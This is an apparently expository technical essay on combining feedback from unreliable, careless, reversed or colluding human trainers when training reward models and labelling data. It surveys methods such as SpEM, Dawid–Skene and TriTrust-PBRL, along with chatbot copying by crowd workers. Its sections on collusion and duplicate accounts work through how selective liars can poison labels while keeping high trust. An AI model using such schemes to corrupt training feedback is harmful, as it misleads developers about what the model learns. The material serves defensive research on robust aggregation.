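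Suppose three independent trainers are each right 80% of the time, so their majority is right about 90% of the time. If the system wrongly removes one of them and tosses a coin when the other two disagree, accuracy falls to 80%. If it instead underestimates that trainer's C as 0.6, the trainer's weight falls from 1.39 to 0.41, which is still enough to break every tie between the other two, so accuracy stays at about 90%.

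Undetected careless trainers can also reduce accuracy. Adding one random clicker to two good trainers with equal votes leaves accuracy at 80%, because the clicker only breaks ties. Adding three would lower it to 72.5%.

Raykar and Yu's SpEM algorithm removes spammers while it estimates the correct answers. It adds a prior to EM that pulls each trainer's sensitivity + specificity − 1 towards zero. SpEM learns a separate strength for this pull for each trainer from the data. The pull grows stronger for trainers whose answers look uninformative and weaker for the others. When its strength passes a threshold, SpEM removes the trainer and re-estimates everything without them.

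In a simulation, five good annotators and up to 100 spammers all labelled 100 items. SpEM identified almost 90% of the spammers. Plain EM found about 40% when anyone scoring within 0.05 of zero counted as a spammer. Much of this difference comes from the narrow cutoff. With 50 good and 50 bad items, the score of an annotator who tosses a coin has a standard error of 0.1, so the cutoff would catch only about 38% of such annotators even if the correct answers were known.

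SpEM's combined labels were only slightly more accurate than EM's, mainly when more than 70% of annotators were spammers. With enough items, the two were equally accurate, because EM already gives uninformative annotators almost no weight. Removing spammers mainly helps by letting the developer stop paying for useless answers, which requires detecting them early. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers after paying them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

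Removal did worse with the real spammers that Fleisig and colleagues studied. They ranked annotators by three standard methods and removed the lowest-ranked ones. In the survey of crowd workers, treating everyone as honest classified 81% of them correctly, and none of the methods did better. In the conversation ratings, two methods helped slightly, and worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average answers further from those of the honest annotators, although far more than 5% were spammers. Both datasets consisted of opinions, so the filters probably removed more honest people than they would have on factual questions.

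Methods based on agreement also missed artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer, because their answers matched most people's. MACE, a model from 2013, can represent this behaviour because it estimates how often each person answers without judging and which answers they give when they do so. It identified these spammers perfectly in the conversation ratings but did poorly in the survey, where most honest answers clustered around the same value.

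Reducing a trainer's weight works better if the system tracks which mistakes they make. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* includes a simulation in which annotators' error rates depended on the correct answer. Dawid–Skene, which gives each person a confusion matrix, beat the majority vote by 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points. Giving each person a single weight gained at most 1.6 points.

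### Weighting single answers

Even a full confusion matrix describes only a trainer's average behaviour. A trainer who is right 90% of the time on 100 items and then clicks at random on the next 100 averages 70%. The log-odds rule would give every answer a weight of 0.85, although the careful answers should get 2.20 and the random ones 0.

Weighting each answer separately could preserve the good half of this person's work, but a single answer gives little evidence of whether the person took care. The system needs other evidence, such as how long the answer took or, as in RE-PO, the preference of the language model being trained.

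Speed is also an ambiguous sign of carelessness, because experts may work quickly. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) therefore combines time with accuracy and suspicious answer patterns. It recommends excluding only workers who get the worst rating on all three, and checking less clear cases by hand.

### How common is copying from chatbots?

Estimates of how many crowd workers use language models vary with the task, the platform and the method of detection. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimates that about a third of 161 Prolific workers used one when asked to summarise scientific abstracts in 2023. Use may be lower on other tasks, because summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants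 in mid-2025 and reports that about 9% submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in 2025. They flagged participants who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using AI, which were 8% of the 50 on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and the signs of copying are indirect, but the difference between platforms is too large to be due to chance.

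Programs that complete surveys without a person seem to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were a much bigger problem. The detected responses looked more like the work of traditional bots than of language models, which fits Mechanical Turk's history of "bot problems" reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

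Companies that train language models have had similar problems. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc, about a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT, and in many cases were still paid.

Preventing copying is difficult. In the summarising study, directly asking people not to use language models and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, but at least 27.5% of that group may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

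Researchers also disagree about what to do with answers they suspect came from a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 had noticed chatbot use. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers, 27% kept them with a warning label and 14% kept them without special treatment; some did more than one of these. About 39% blocked the workers.

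These studies mainly looked for copying in written answers. A preference comparison needs only a click, so a trainer who asks a chatbot which text is better leaves no pasted text behind.

### Why copied answers can look reliable

Answers copied from a language model are often good. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A worker who copies may therefore look better than one who does the work. The keystroke study found that suspected copiers outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

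Gold questions still catch some people who copy answers from chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three leading chatbots all answered the check correctly, so someone who copied every answer would probably have passed. Xu and Malkin suggest that the suspected users relied on chatbots for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

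Copying misleads agreement-based methods even when the chatbot makes many mistakes. Suppose two trainers copy from the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and a third works independently with the same accuracy. On the scale from −1 to 1 used earlier to infer reliability from agreement, each has a true value of 0.6. The copiers always agree, so their average product is 1, while each copier's product with the honest trainer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The formula gives

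copier: a² = 1 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, so C = 1,

honest trainer: a² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 1 = 0.13, so C = 0.68.

The system would rate both copiers as perfect and the honest trainer as much worse, although all three are right equally often. It would then accept every mistake the chatbot made.

Real chatbots do not give identical answers each time, but their errors are closely related. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so averaging 30 answers was equivalent to averaging only about 1.1 independent ones. Even between different models, the errors had a correlation of 0.591.

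*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes giving less weight to answers from the same base model, so that together they count as roughly one vote. This is practical when the developer runs the models. With human trainers, the developer would first have to find out who had copied, and none of the 150 people in Xu and Malkin's Prolific surveys admitted to using a chatbot.

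## Can a consistently wrong trainer be used instead of discarded?

Ivo calls every good move the cup-clearing robot makes "wrong" and every bad one "right". When reversed, his answers are identical to Ruth's, so removing him as a developer might remove a careless trainer would lose good information.

Reversing a trainer's answers recovers what the trainer knows if the trainer is consistently wrong, the system can learn this from the data, and the system can determine which side of a disagreement is right. Any of these conditions can fail even if the other two hold.

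### What a reversed trainer is worth

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, put a number on the benefit for yes-or-no tasks. If each worker is correct with probability p, they define the quality of the crowd as

q = the average of (2p − 1)².

A worker who is always wrong adds as much to this average, q, as one who is always right, and a worker who guesses at random adds nothing. The number of answers needed per task to reduce the error rate to ε grows in proportion to (1/q) × log(1/ε).

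Suppose two-thirds of a crowd are right 90% of the time and the other third are wrong 90% of the time. The crowd's quality is 0.64, the same as if everybody were right 90% of the time. If the developer pays for the answers from the third who are usually wrong but ignores them, the quality falls to 0.43, and each task needs one and a half times as many answers.

For this result, Karger and colleagues assume that the average p is above one half, because a crowd in which everyone is always wrong also has q = 1, and "there is no way we can correct for this".

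### When the trainer is not consistent

A trainer who reverses a random half of their answers is no more accurate than a coin toss, and reversing all their answers doesn't change that. A trainer who reverses a random quarter is still right 75% of the time, so the system should follow their answers but give them less weight. Sara lies only about the glasses, so reversing all her answers would correct one label in the original example and make five correct ones wrong.

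Even perfect consistency is less useful when there are more than two possible answers. If a trainer always picks a wrong answer at random from four options, their choice rules out only one option, which provides 0.42 bits of information, compared with 2 bits from a trainer who is always right. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) therefore divides the weight of such a trainer equally among the answers they did not choose. A trainer who always swaps the same two answers provides more information, since a confusion matrix can represent the swap and undo it.

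### When there is too little data to tell

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, gave each user a signed coefficient in the scaled model of preference comparisons. Its size measures the user's accuracy, and its sign indicates whether the user is trustworthy. They started every coefficient at 1, which assumes that most users are trustworthy.

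In one of their simulations, three accurate users and six much less accurate ones compared 20 items. The researchers then reversed the answers of one accurate user and two of the less accurate ones. The table shows Kendall's tau, averaged over 100 runs.

| Answers per user | Plain Bradley–Terry, nobody reversed | Plain Bradley–Terry, a third reversed | Signed coefficients, nobody reversed | Signed coefficients, a third reversed |
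|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 | 0.836 | 0.569 | 0.930 | 0.926 |
| About 76 | 0.663 | 0.305 | 0.805 | 0.709 |

When each user gave 300 answers, reversing the answers of a third of the users barely reduced the signed model's performance. With 76 answers each, average performance fell by about 0.1, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.051 to 0.380. Both changes would result if about six runs in 100 ranked everything backwards and the rest worked as well as before.

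A system that is unsure whether a trainer is usually wrong can reverse the trainer's answers but give them less weight. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the trainer is wrong nine times out of ten, and a 20% chance that they are right nine times out of ten. A reversed answer is then correct with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so its weight is 1.05 instead of the 2.20 it would have if the system were certain. If the two chances are equal, the weight is zero. This works for a single answer, but adding up many such weights would make the system overconfident, because a mistake about whether the trainer is usually wrong affects all of their answers at once.

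*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses a more cautious method. It sorts annotators into an honest group and an adversarial group, then uses EM to combine the adversaries' answers into one label per item. It adds these labels to the honest annotators' answers as if they came from one more annotator. To limit the damage from people sorted into the wrong group, it supplies the extra label only for items that enough annotators have answered. The adversaries share one vote however many there are, which limits both the harm they can do and the information the system can recover from them.

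### When nobody knows which side is right

More feedback alone cannot show which trainers are right and which are consistently wrong, because the data would fit equally well if every trainer's reliability and every answer were reversed together. The system needs an outside reference, such as the environment reward that Yamagata and colleagues use, or it must assume that most trainers are reliable. TriTrust-PBRL, which Hosseini and colleagues published in January 2026 and revised in November, assumes a reliable majority.

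PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. The system learns a reward model R from comparisons of short clips. It uses the scaled model but replaces β with a coefficient αₖ for each trainer k, which may be negative. If clip A's score exceeds clip B's by Δ, trainer k prefers A with probability σ(αₖΔ).

The system doesn't sort trainers into types. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the observed answers more probable, moves the coefficients apart. After each comparison it changes αₖ in proportion to

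(y − σ(αₖΔ)) × Δ,

where y is 1 if the trainer chose A and 0 if the trainer chose B.

Suppose the reward model correctly puts A two points ahead. A reliable trainer chooses A, a reversed one chooses B, and a noisy one chooses each half the time. The average push on each coefficient depends on its current value:

| Trainer | Coefficient now −0.5 | Coefficient now 0 | Coefficient now 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
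| Reliable | +1.46 | +1.00 | +0.54 |
| Noisy | +0.46 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Reversed | −0.54 | −1.00 | −1.46 |

Starting from any of these values, the reliable trainer's coefficient rises and the reversed trainer's falls. The noisy trainer's coefficient moves towards zero, whether it starts positive or negative. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this movement towards zero holds on average for any mixture of score differences.

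The coefficients also affect how the reward model learns from each comparison, which changes clip A's lead over clip B in proportion to αₖ × (y − σ(αₖΔ)). When the clips are level, a vote for B from a trainer with a coefficient of −1 raises A's lead as much as a vote for A from a trainer with a coefficient of +1, while a trainer with a coefficient of zero has no effect.

This assumes that the reward model ranks the clips correctly. If it wrongly ranked B higher, the reliable and reversed trainers would swap rows in the table, and the system would learn to trust the reversed trainer and reverse the reliable one's feedback. The noisy trainer's coefficient would still move towards zero.

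### How the system settles the direction

Three adjustments make training more stable, and together they determine which direction the system chooses.

The system first passes each coefficient through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then divides all of them by the largest absolute value. Coefficients of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.02 become 1, 0.5 and −1. Without the division, small coefficients early in training would leave the reward model with almost nothing to learn from. The normalised values are relative, so even if every trainer guesses, at least one has a trust of 1 or −1.

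The second adjustment splits the loss into two paths. The trust path freezes the reward differences and trains only the coefficients, while the other path trains the reward model. The January version used a single loss that gave more weight to trainers with larger coefficients, so the loss could fall just because weight moved to the trainer whose answers were easiest to predict. The trust path has no such weights, so changing a coefficient lowers the loss only if the change improves the predictions.

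The reward model initially scores every clip zero. The coefficients all start at 0.01, which normalisation turns into 1, so all trainers initially have equal weight. The coefficients can't change until the reward model does, because their updates are multiplied by a reward difference that is still zero. The reward model therefore changes first, following the trainers' combined answers.

On average, a perfectly reliable trainer pushes the reward model half a unit towards the truth at this point, a perfect adversary pushes it half a unit away, and a noisy trainer does neither. Three reliable trainers and one adversary therefore give a net push of one unit towards the truth, while one reliable trainer and three adversaries give a net push of one unit away from it. The coefficients start to separate only after this push, and its direction determines how they separate. Like MTIRL, the system starts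 with an unweighted vote and estimates each trainer's reliability afterwards.

A random starting reward upsets this order, because the coefficients begin to move before the trainers have corrected the reward. They also move fast, because normalisation multiplies their updates by about 100 while all of them are near 0.01. If the random reward disagrees with the reliable trainers, those trainers' coefficients can turn negative almost at once.

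### What the identifiability theorem proves

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the comparisons determine the reward and the coefficients almost completely. Any two solutions that predict the same answers must be related by

R′ = aR + b and α′ₖ = αₖ/a,

for some constants a and b, where a is not zero. The constant b has no effect on comparisons. Normalisation fixes the size of a at 1, because the largest coefficient must have size 1 in both solutions. This leaves a = 1 or a = −1, which is the sign ambiguity.

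The conditions concern overlap, and they apply to trainers whose coefficients are not zero:

- A chain of comparisons must connect every clip to every other clip.
- A chain of shared comparisons must connect every trainer to every other trainer. Two trainers are directly linked if both have judged the same pair of clips and the two clips differ in reward.

Shared pairs let the system check whether trainers agree. Suppose Ruth compares only clips A and B, and Ivo compares only B and C. If Ivo usually picks B, either he is reliable and B is better, or he is reversed and C is better. The system can't tell which from Ruth's answers about A and B. If she also judged B and C, it could compare her answers with Ivo's, because her coefficient and his would have to explain the same difference between those clips.

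The theorem also assumes that we know the exact probability of each answer. Real data only provide estimates of these probabilities.

In the robot experiments, no two trainers judged the same pair, so the second condition never held. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the coefficients separated anyway, probably because the reward model cannot score each clip independently. If clip C looks much like clip A, the model has to give them similar scores, so Ruth's answers about A limit how it can interpret Ivo's answers about C. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not cover it, and how much the effect helps depends on how well the reward model generalises between clips.

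### Finding the right direction in simulations

The synthetic tests examined the choice of direction without a robot. Each clip was a path of 50 steps, and its true reward was the sum of one bounded number per step. A run succeeded if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one, so it could fail by learning either the reverse of the true reward or something only loosely related to it.

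With three reliable trainers and one adversary, the stabilised system succeeded in all 200 runs. With a large random starting reward, it succeeded in 36% of runs. With one reliable trainer and three adversaries, the stabilised system never succeeded.

A separate sweep varied the size of the starting reward differences. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs that succeeded.

| Group of four trainers | Start at 0 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 1.4 | Start at 6 |
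|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 adversary | 100 | 98.5 | 34.5 | 16.0 |
| 2 reliable, 1 adversary, 1 noisy | 100 | 92.0 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 100 | 100 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversaries | 0.5 | 5.0 | 60.5 | 81.5 |

The third row has no adversary, yet a large starting value ruined most runs. In the last row, a large starting value often let the system succeed despite a hostile majority. This isn't useful in practice, because a developer who knew the majority was hostile could simply reverse the result.

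An ordinary neural network would start with differences of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 on these clips, so the contrast between 100% and 36% overstates how much the zero start improves on normal practice. Without the zero start, the success rate was between 98.5% and 100% for the first group and between 92% and 98% for the second, and the zero start raised both. The pattern was the same for clips of 10 to 200 steps.

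The researchers also tested 66 mixtures of reliable, noisy and adversarial trainers. Apart from the size of the start, the outcome depended mainly on how many reliable trainers there were compared with adversaries. Noisy trainers don't count towards either side, which is why the second group in the table succeeded even though only half its members were reliable.

Counting trainers is a good guide to the outcome in the simulation because the adversaries were wrong as often as the reliable trainers were right. By the same arithmetic as before, a trainer's average push at the start is C − 0.5. Three trainers who are right 60% of the time push the reward model 0.3 units towards the truth, but two adversaries who are wrong 90% of the time push it 0.8 units away, so the honest trainers lose despite being the majority. This group also fails Karger and colleagues' condition, since its average reliability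 is 0.4. A developer with many mediocre trainers and a few skilled saboteurs therefore cannot rely on outnumbering the saboteurs. A trainer who submits more comparisons also pushes harder if the system draws comparisons evenly from a common pool.

### Trainers who reverse only some answers

Hosseini and colleagues then kept three reliable trainers and made the fourth a weaker adversary. Two versions preferred the worse clip but judged less sharply, with true coefficients of −0.5 and −0.25 instead of −1. The system estimated negative coefficients for both, closer to zero for the weaker one. Another version reversed a random half of its answers, and its estimated coefficient ended up at about zero. A version that reversed a random quarter had a slightly negative estimate briefly, then a slightly positive one.

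All of these are the right response to the trainer's average behaviour. The coefficients reached their final levels within the first few dozen of 400 training steps. An adversary who lies at random part of the time therefore seems to lose most of their influence. The test did not include someone like Sara, whose lies depend on what the robot is doing. Hosseini and colleagues list trust that depends on the situation as future work.

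### Results on simulated robots

The main robot experiments combined three reliable trainers with either one adversary or one noisy trainer. TriTrust-PBRL runs on top of PEBBLE, a 2021 method for learning from comparisons that treats all answers equally. The baselines were plain PEBBLE and two 2024 methods, RIME and MCP, which try to handle unreliable comparisons without using the trainers' identities. An oracle agent, trained directly on the true reward, showed what was achievable.

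With the adversary in the group, agents on Sweep-Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a target area, succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the oracle. On Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal learns to run, TriTrust-PBRL earned a reward of about 800, while no other method exceeded 570. TriTrust-PBRL also did well at opening a door, where plain PEBBLE's performance dropped sharply. In each task, the adversary's coefficient became negative and the other three trainers' coefficients became positive.

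TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller when a noisy trainer replaced the adversary. In the January results, RIME kept pace with it for much of the training on Sweep-Into, and all the methods performed similarly on Cheetah-Run. This makes sense because reversing a noisy trainer's feedback recovers nothing, and methods that discount doubtful comparisons already deal with most of the problem.

Comparing TriTrust-PBRL with these baselines may overstate the benefit of reversal. PEBBLE, RIME and MCP were not designed for a trainer who is consistently wrong, and they don't use the record of who gave which answer. Much of TriTrust-PBRL's advantage could come from having that record. To isolate the benefit of reversal, we would compare TriTrust-PBRL with a system that identifies the adversary equally well but discards their answers.

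Hosseini and colleagues report that an adversary often helped the system more than a noisy trainer did, which comes close to testing whether using a consistently wrong trainer is better than discarding one. Ignoring a noisy trainer is equivalent to removing them, so an adversary who helps more than a trainer the system has learned to ignore must be contributing information. If one trainer in four is an adversary, successfully reversing that trainer's answers turns a quarter of the comparisons from harmful to useful.

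The benefit depends on having enough feedback to find the adversary. The January version also tested groups of five trainers on a simulated walker, with between 500 and 10,000 comparisons. With 500 to 1,000 comparisons, groups of mostly reliable trainers did well, but groups with several adversaries did badly. Mixed groups often improved sharply only at around 5,000, and more feedback did not help groups dominated by adversaries.

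Some groups improved at 5,000 comparisons and got worse again at 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model lead the agent to behave unhelpfully, so the clips it later shows to its trainers are less informative. A fixed collection of answers does not have this problem, but an agent that has learned a reversed reward will keep producing bad behaviour for people to compare.

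### Reversal with real people

Every trainer in these tests of TriTrust-PBRL was a program, and most of the adversaries reversed their answers consistently, as assumed in the model. Shejole and colleagues used real workers' comparisons but added simulated adversaries.

Jin and colleagues fitted signed coefficients to answers from real people alone. They asked 199 Mechanical Turk workers which of two countries had the larger population, for pairs drawn from 15 countries. The signed model ordered 94 of the 105 pairs correctly, compared with 93 for Crowd-BT and 92 for plain Bradley–Terry. The two-pair gain over plain Bradley–Terry could come entirely from giving careless workers less weight, without reversing anyone's answers. A negative coefficient would also be harder to interpret for questions without a factual answer, because a person who legitimately wants something different from the rest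 of the group can receive one.

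## What if adversarial trainers hide or work together?

A trainer who wants one particular judgement to go wrong has no reason to lie about the others. Sara lies only about the glasses, and her good record gives that lie more weight. The lie is even harder to resist when several trainers tell it.

### How earned trust outvotes honest trainers

Suppose three colluders answer 95 of every 100 items correctly and give the same wrong answer to the other five. Four honest trainers are each right 80% of the time on every kind of item. A system that measures reliability perfectly gives each colluder C = 0.95 and each honest trainer C = 0.8.

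On an item the colluders have chosen, their combined log-odds weight is 3 × log(0.95/0.05) = 8.8. Even if all four honest trainers answer correctly, their combined weight is only 4 × log(0.8/0.2) = 5.5, so the system accepts the lie at odds of 27 to 1. Seven honest trainers, all answering correctly, would be needed to outweigh the three colluders.

The estimates are accurate, because the colluders are right 95% of the time. But that figure is an average over all items, and the system applies it to items the colluders picked. The system also counts one joint decision as three independent judgements. If it counted the colluders once, their combined weight would be 2.9, and the odds would favour four honest trainers who agreed by about 13 to 1.

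Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the collusion either. The four honest trainers alone, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right about 90% of the time. Adding the colluders raises accuracy to 95% because their votes make the label correct on every ordinary item, even though every item they want to corrupt is labeled wrong.

Capping trainers' weights helps less than one might expect. If no weight could exceed 1.39, the value for C = 0.8, the honest side would win only when all four of its trainers were right, which happens 41% of the time. The cap would also waste much of what a real expert knows.

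### Why rare lies are hard to detect

Collusion does leave a trace in how often trainers agree. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, write the probability that two trainers agree on a yes-or-no item as

P(agree) = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2c,

where e₁ and e₂ are their average error rates. The last term, c, is the covariance of their chances of error, which is positive when they tend to go wrong on the same items. For a trainer whose error rate is the same on every item, c is zero with everybody.

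The three colluders above always agree, whereas independent trainers with the same error rates would agree on 90.5% of items, a difference that a system could detect. Collusion is much harder to detect if the colluders otherwise behave like ordinary trainers. Suppose they lie together on 1% of items and are independently right 80% of the time on the rest. Any two then agree on 68.3% of items, compared with 67.1% for independent trainers with the same error rates. Even with their exact error rates, a system would need about 5,400 shared items before that difference reached twice its standard error. Honest trainers who find the same items difficult also agree more often than independent trainers would.

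*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* ran into this limit in simulation. Its method, which sorts annotators into two groups, relies on the fact that honest annotators' agreement rates follow a simple common pattern. It makes these assumptions:

- Honest annotators follow the Dawid–Skene model and are better than chance.
- Their number exceeds K², where K is the number of possible answers, and their confusion matrices differ. That means at least five honest people for yes-or-no questions and ten for questions with three answers.
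- Adversaries may coordinate and see the items, but not the honest annotators' answers.

In the simulation, which had 60 annotators and 5,000 three-way questions, the method lost far less accuracy than plain Dawid–Skene when adversaries gave the same wrong answer to half of the items. But when 30% of annotators were adversaries who behaved like honest people on most items and lied about only a few, it put everybody in one group and found no adversaries. The tests on real datasets added simulated adversaries who corrupted 50% or 90% of the items, so they are weak evidence of how the method would handle someone like Sara. There is also no proof that the method works.

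### Defences that rely on an honest majority

Kleindessner and Awasthi's proof allows almost half of the trainers to behave in any way, including colluding perfectly. Agreement rates alone are not enough to identify the honest trainers, because seven trainers, for example, give 21 agreement rates but 28 unknowns (seven error rates and 21 covariances). To make the solution unique, Kleindessner and Awasthi assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n trainers make independent errors at a fixed rate below one half. These trainers don't have to be identified in advance. The system can then give log-odds weights to the trainers whose errors look independent and no weight to the rest.

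Four honest trainers out of seven do not meet this condition, because the theorem requires seven honest people against three colluders. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case where exactly half of the crowd is honest and two solutions fit the agreement rates perfectly. In one, the first half is honest and the second half is colluding, and in the other the roles are swapped.

The bound on the error in the estimated reliabilities also improves slowly with data. It grows with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, and that error shrinks with the square root of the number of shared items. To halve the bound, a developer would need 256 times as many shared items.

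Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, use workers' reputations instead. When some workers label an item "right" and others label it "wrong", their simpler algorithm divides one penalty point equally among the first group and another equally among the second, so each worker in the smaller group gets a larger penalty. A worker's reputation depends on their average penalty, and the algorithm treats workers with high averages as adversaries.

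For the five people judging the robot, Carla and Sara would have the lowest average penalty (0.35), followed by Ruth (0.38), Ned (0.40) and Ivo (0.53). The method needs a solid honest majority, which this group lacks. Averaging also lets a worker offset the penalty for a few lies by giving many uncontroversial answers. The second algorithm adds up penalties instead. For each side of a disagreement, it assigns the whole penalty point to one worker, spreading these points as evenly as possible. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that this version limits the damage from adversaries who know everybody's answers, while the simpler one can classify all of them as honest.

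They also prove a limit on any method that uses only the workers' answers. Even if honest workers never make mistakes, k adversaries can be indistinguishable from k honest workers. The damage they can do depends on which workers judged which items. If only a few honest workers have judged a group of items, equally few adversaries can contradict them there and agree with the crowd everywhere else. A large honest majority on the platform therefore doesn't protect an item that only two honest workers have judged.

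On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspicious workers improved the accuracy of six standard methods by 9.8% on average. This is evidence that the algorithms find workers whose answers lower accuracy, but nobody knows whether those workers were adversarial or just careless.

### When most trainers are hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, do not assume an honest majority. Only a fraction α of the raters has to be reliable, and the others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The aim is to find the best fraction β of a large collection of items. A manager rates a few randomly chosen items after everyone else has finished, so the adversaries cannot adapt to the manager's choices.

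The method works because reliable raters roughly agree about which items are good, so they form one large cluster. If α is 0.2, at most five separate clusters of that size can exist. The manager compares each cluster's verdicts with their own ratings and keeps the cluster that matches best. Two raters may not have rated any of the same items, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table in which large groups of raters have similar rows.

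With 99% probability, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the true best, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this requires

ratings per worker: 1/(β × α³ × ε⁴), and ratings by the manager: 1/(β × ε²).

Surprisingly, neither number grows with the size of the collection, but both can still be very large. For α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 1,000 ratings by the manager and 12.5 million by each worker. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the workers' number could probably be reduced, but the manager's is close to the minimum. The theorem establishes that a hostile majority can be overcome, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

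Reliable raters must also make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager would, though they may be harsher or more lenient. The guarantee covers only average quality, so at ε = 0.1, one worthless item in ten could get through, which is enough to matter to someone who cares about a single item.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, spend the outside checks differently. They assume a trusted expert who is always right, and they use the expert on items where the crowd is divided. Suppose 80% of trainers are hostile, and the other 20% are right at least 99% of the time on every item. The hostile trainers, plus the few honest ones who slip, can put at most 80.2% of the crowd behind a wrong answer. There are two possibilities:

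- More than 80.2% agree. The answer must be right, and no check is necessary.
- Fewer agree. Each side then has at least 19.8% of the crowd. The system asks the expert and removes everyone who was wrong, which is about a fifth of the crowd or more, nearly all of them hostile.

If every trainer judged every item, four such checks would remove almost all the hostile trainers, who could avoid removal only by telling the truth. The method is therefore better suited to catching selective liars than randomly placed gold questions are, because a lie triggers the check when honest trainers contradict it.

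However, the proof requires honest trainers to have a very low error rate on every item, below α/16, or 1.25% in this example. Language-model labellers, which often disagree with each other even after screening, are far from meeting this requirement. The target must also be a rule that the system could learn efficiently from correct labels.

In a related approach, the system produces a short list of possible answers and uses a small amount of trusted data to choose between them. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data is still an open question.

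| Result | Honest trainers needed | Outside information | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | At least n/2 + 2, with independent errors at a fixed rate | None | Proof and experiments |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | A majority | None | Proof and real datasets |
| *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* | More than K², following Dawid–Skene | One trusted annotator, or else an honest majority | Simulated adversaries |
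| Steinhardt and colleagues | Any fraction α, with independent errors | The manager's own ratings | Proof |
| Zeng and Shen | Any fraction α, almost never wrong | An expert who is always right | Proof |

Every method in the table that tolerates a hostile majority uses some information verified from outside. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that if the adversaries are at least as numerous as the honest raters, they can copy the honest raters' behaviour but apply it to a shuffled list of items. Both groups are then equally consistent, and nothing in the answers shows which group is honest. Even one annotator known to be honest can resolve this, as can environment reward.

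### Duplicate accounts

Even when most people are honest, one dishonest person can control most of the accounts. If 60 honest people have one account each and a dishonest person has 61, the honest accounts are in the minority. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Voting theory offers little help. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) discusses rules under which nobody can gain by casting several votes, even different ones. If voters can have any preferences, the only such rule ignores the votes and always gives the same result. If preferences are restricted, other rules also work, but they require either a single vote or a unanimous vote to choose an outcome. These rules prevent a cheat from gaining through extra votes, but for the same reason they make no use of the size of an honest majority.

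A system also can't reliably recognise duplicate reports from their content. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that identical reports can come from copying or from independent observation, and that the two cases call for different conclusions. Bara then had a language model write reports about synthetic documents. A method that assumed the reports were independent became far too confident as the number of reports on the same evidence rose from 1 to 32. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. A filter that grouped similar reports reacted strongly to their style but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of real sources.

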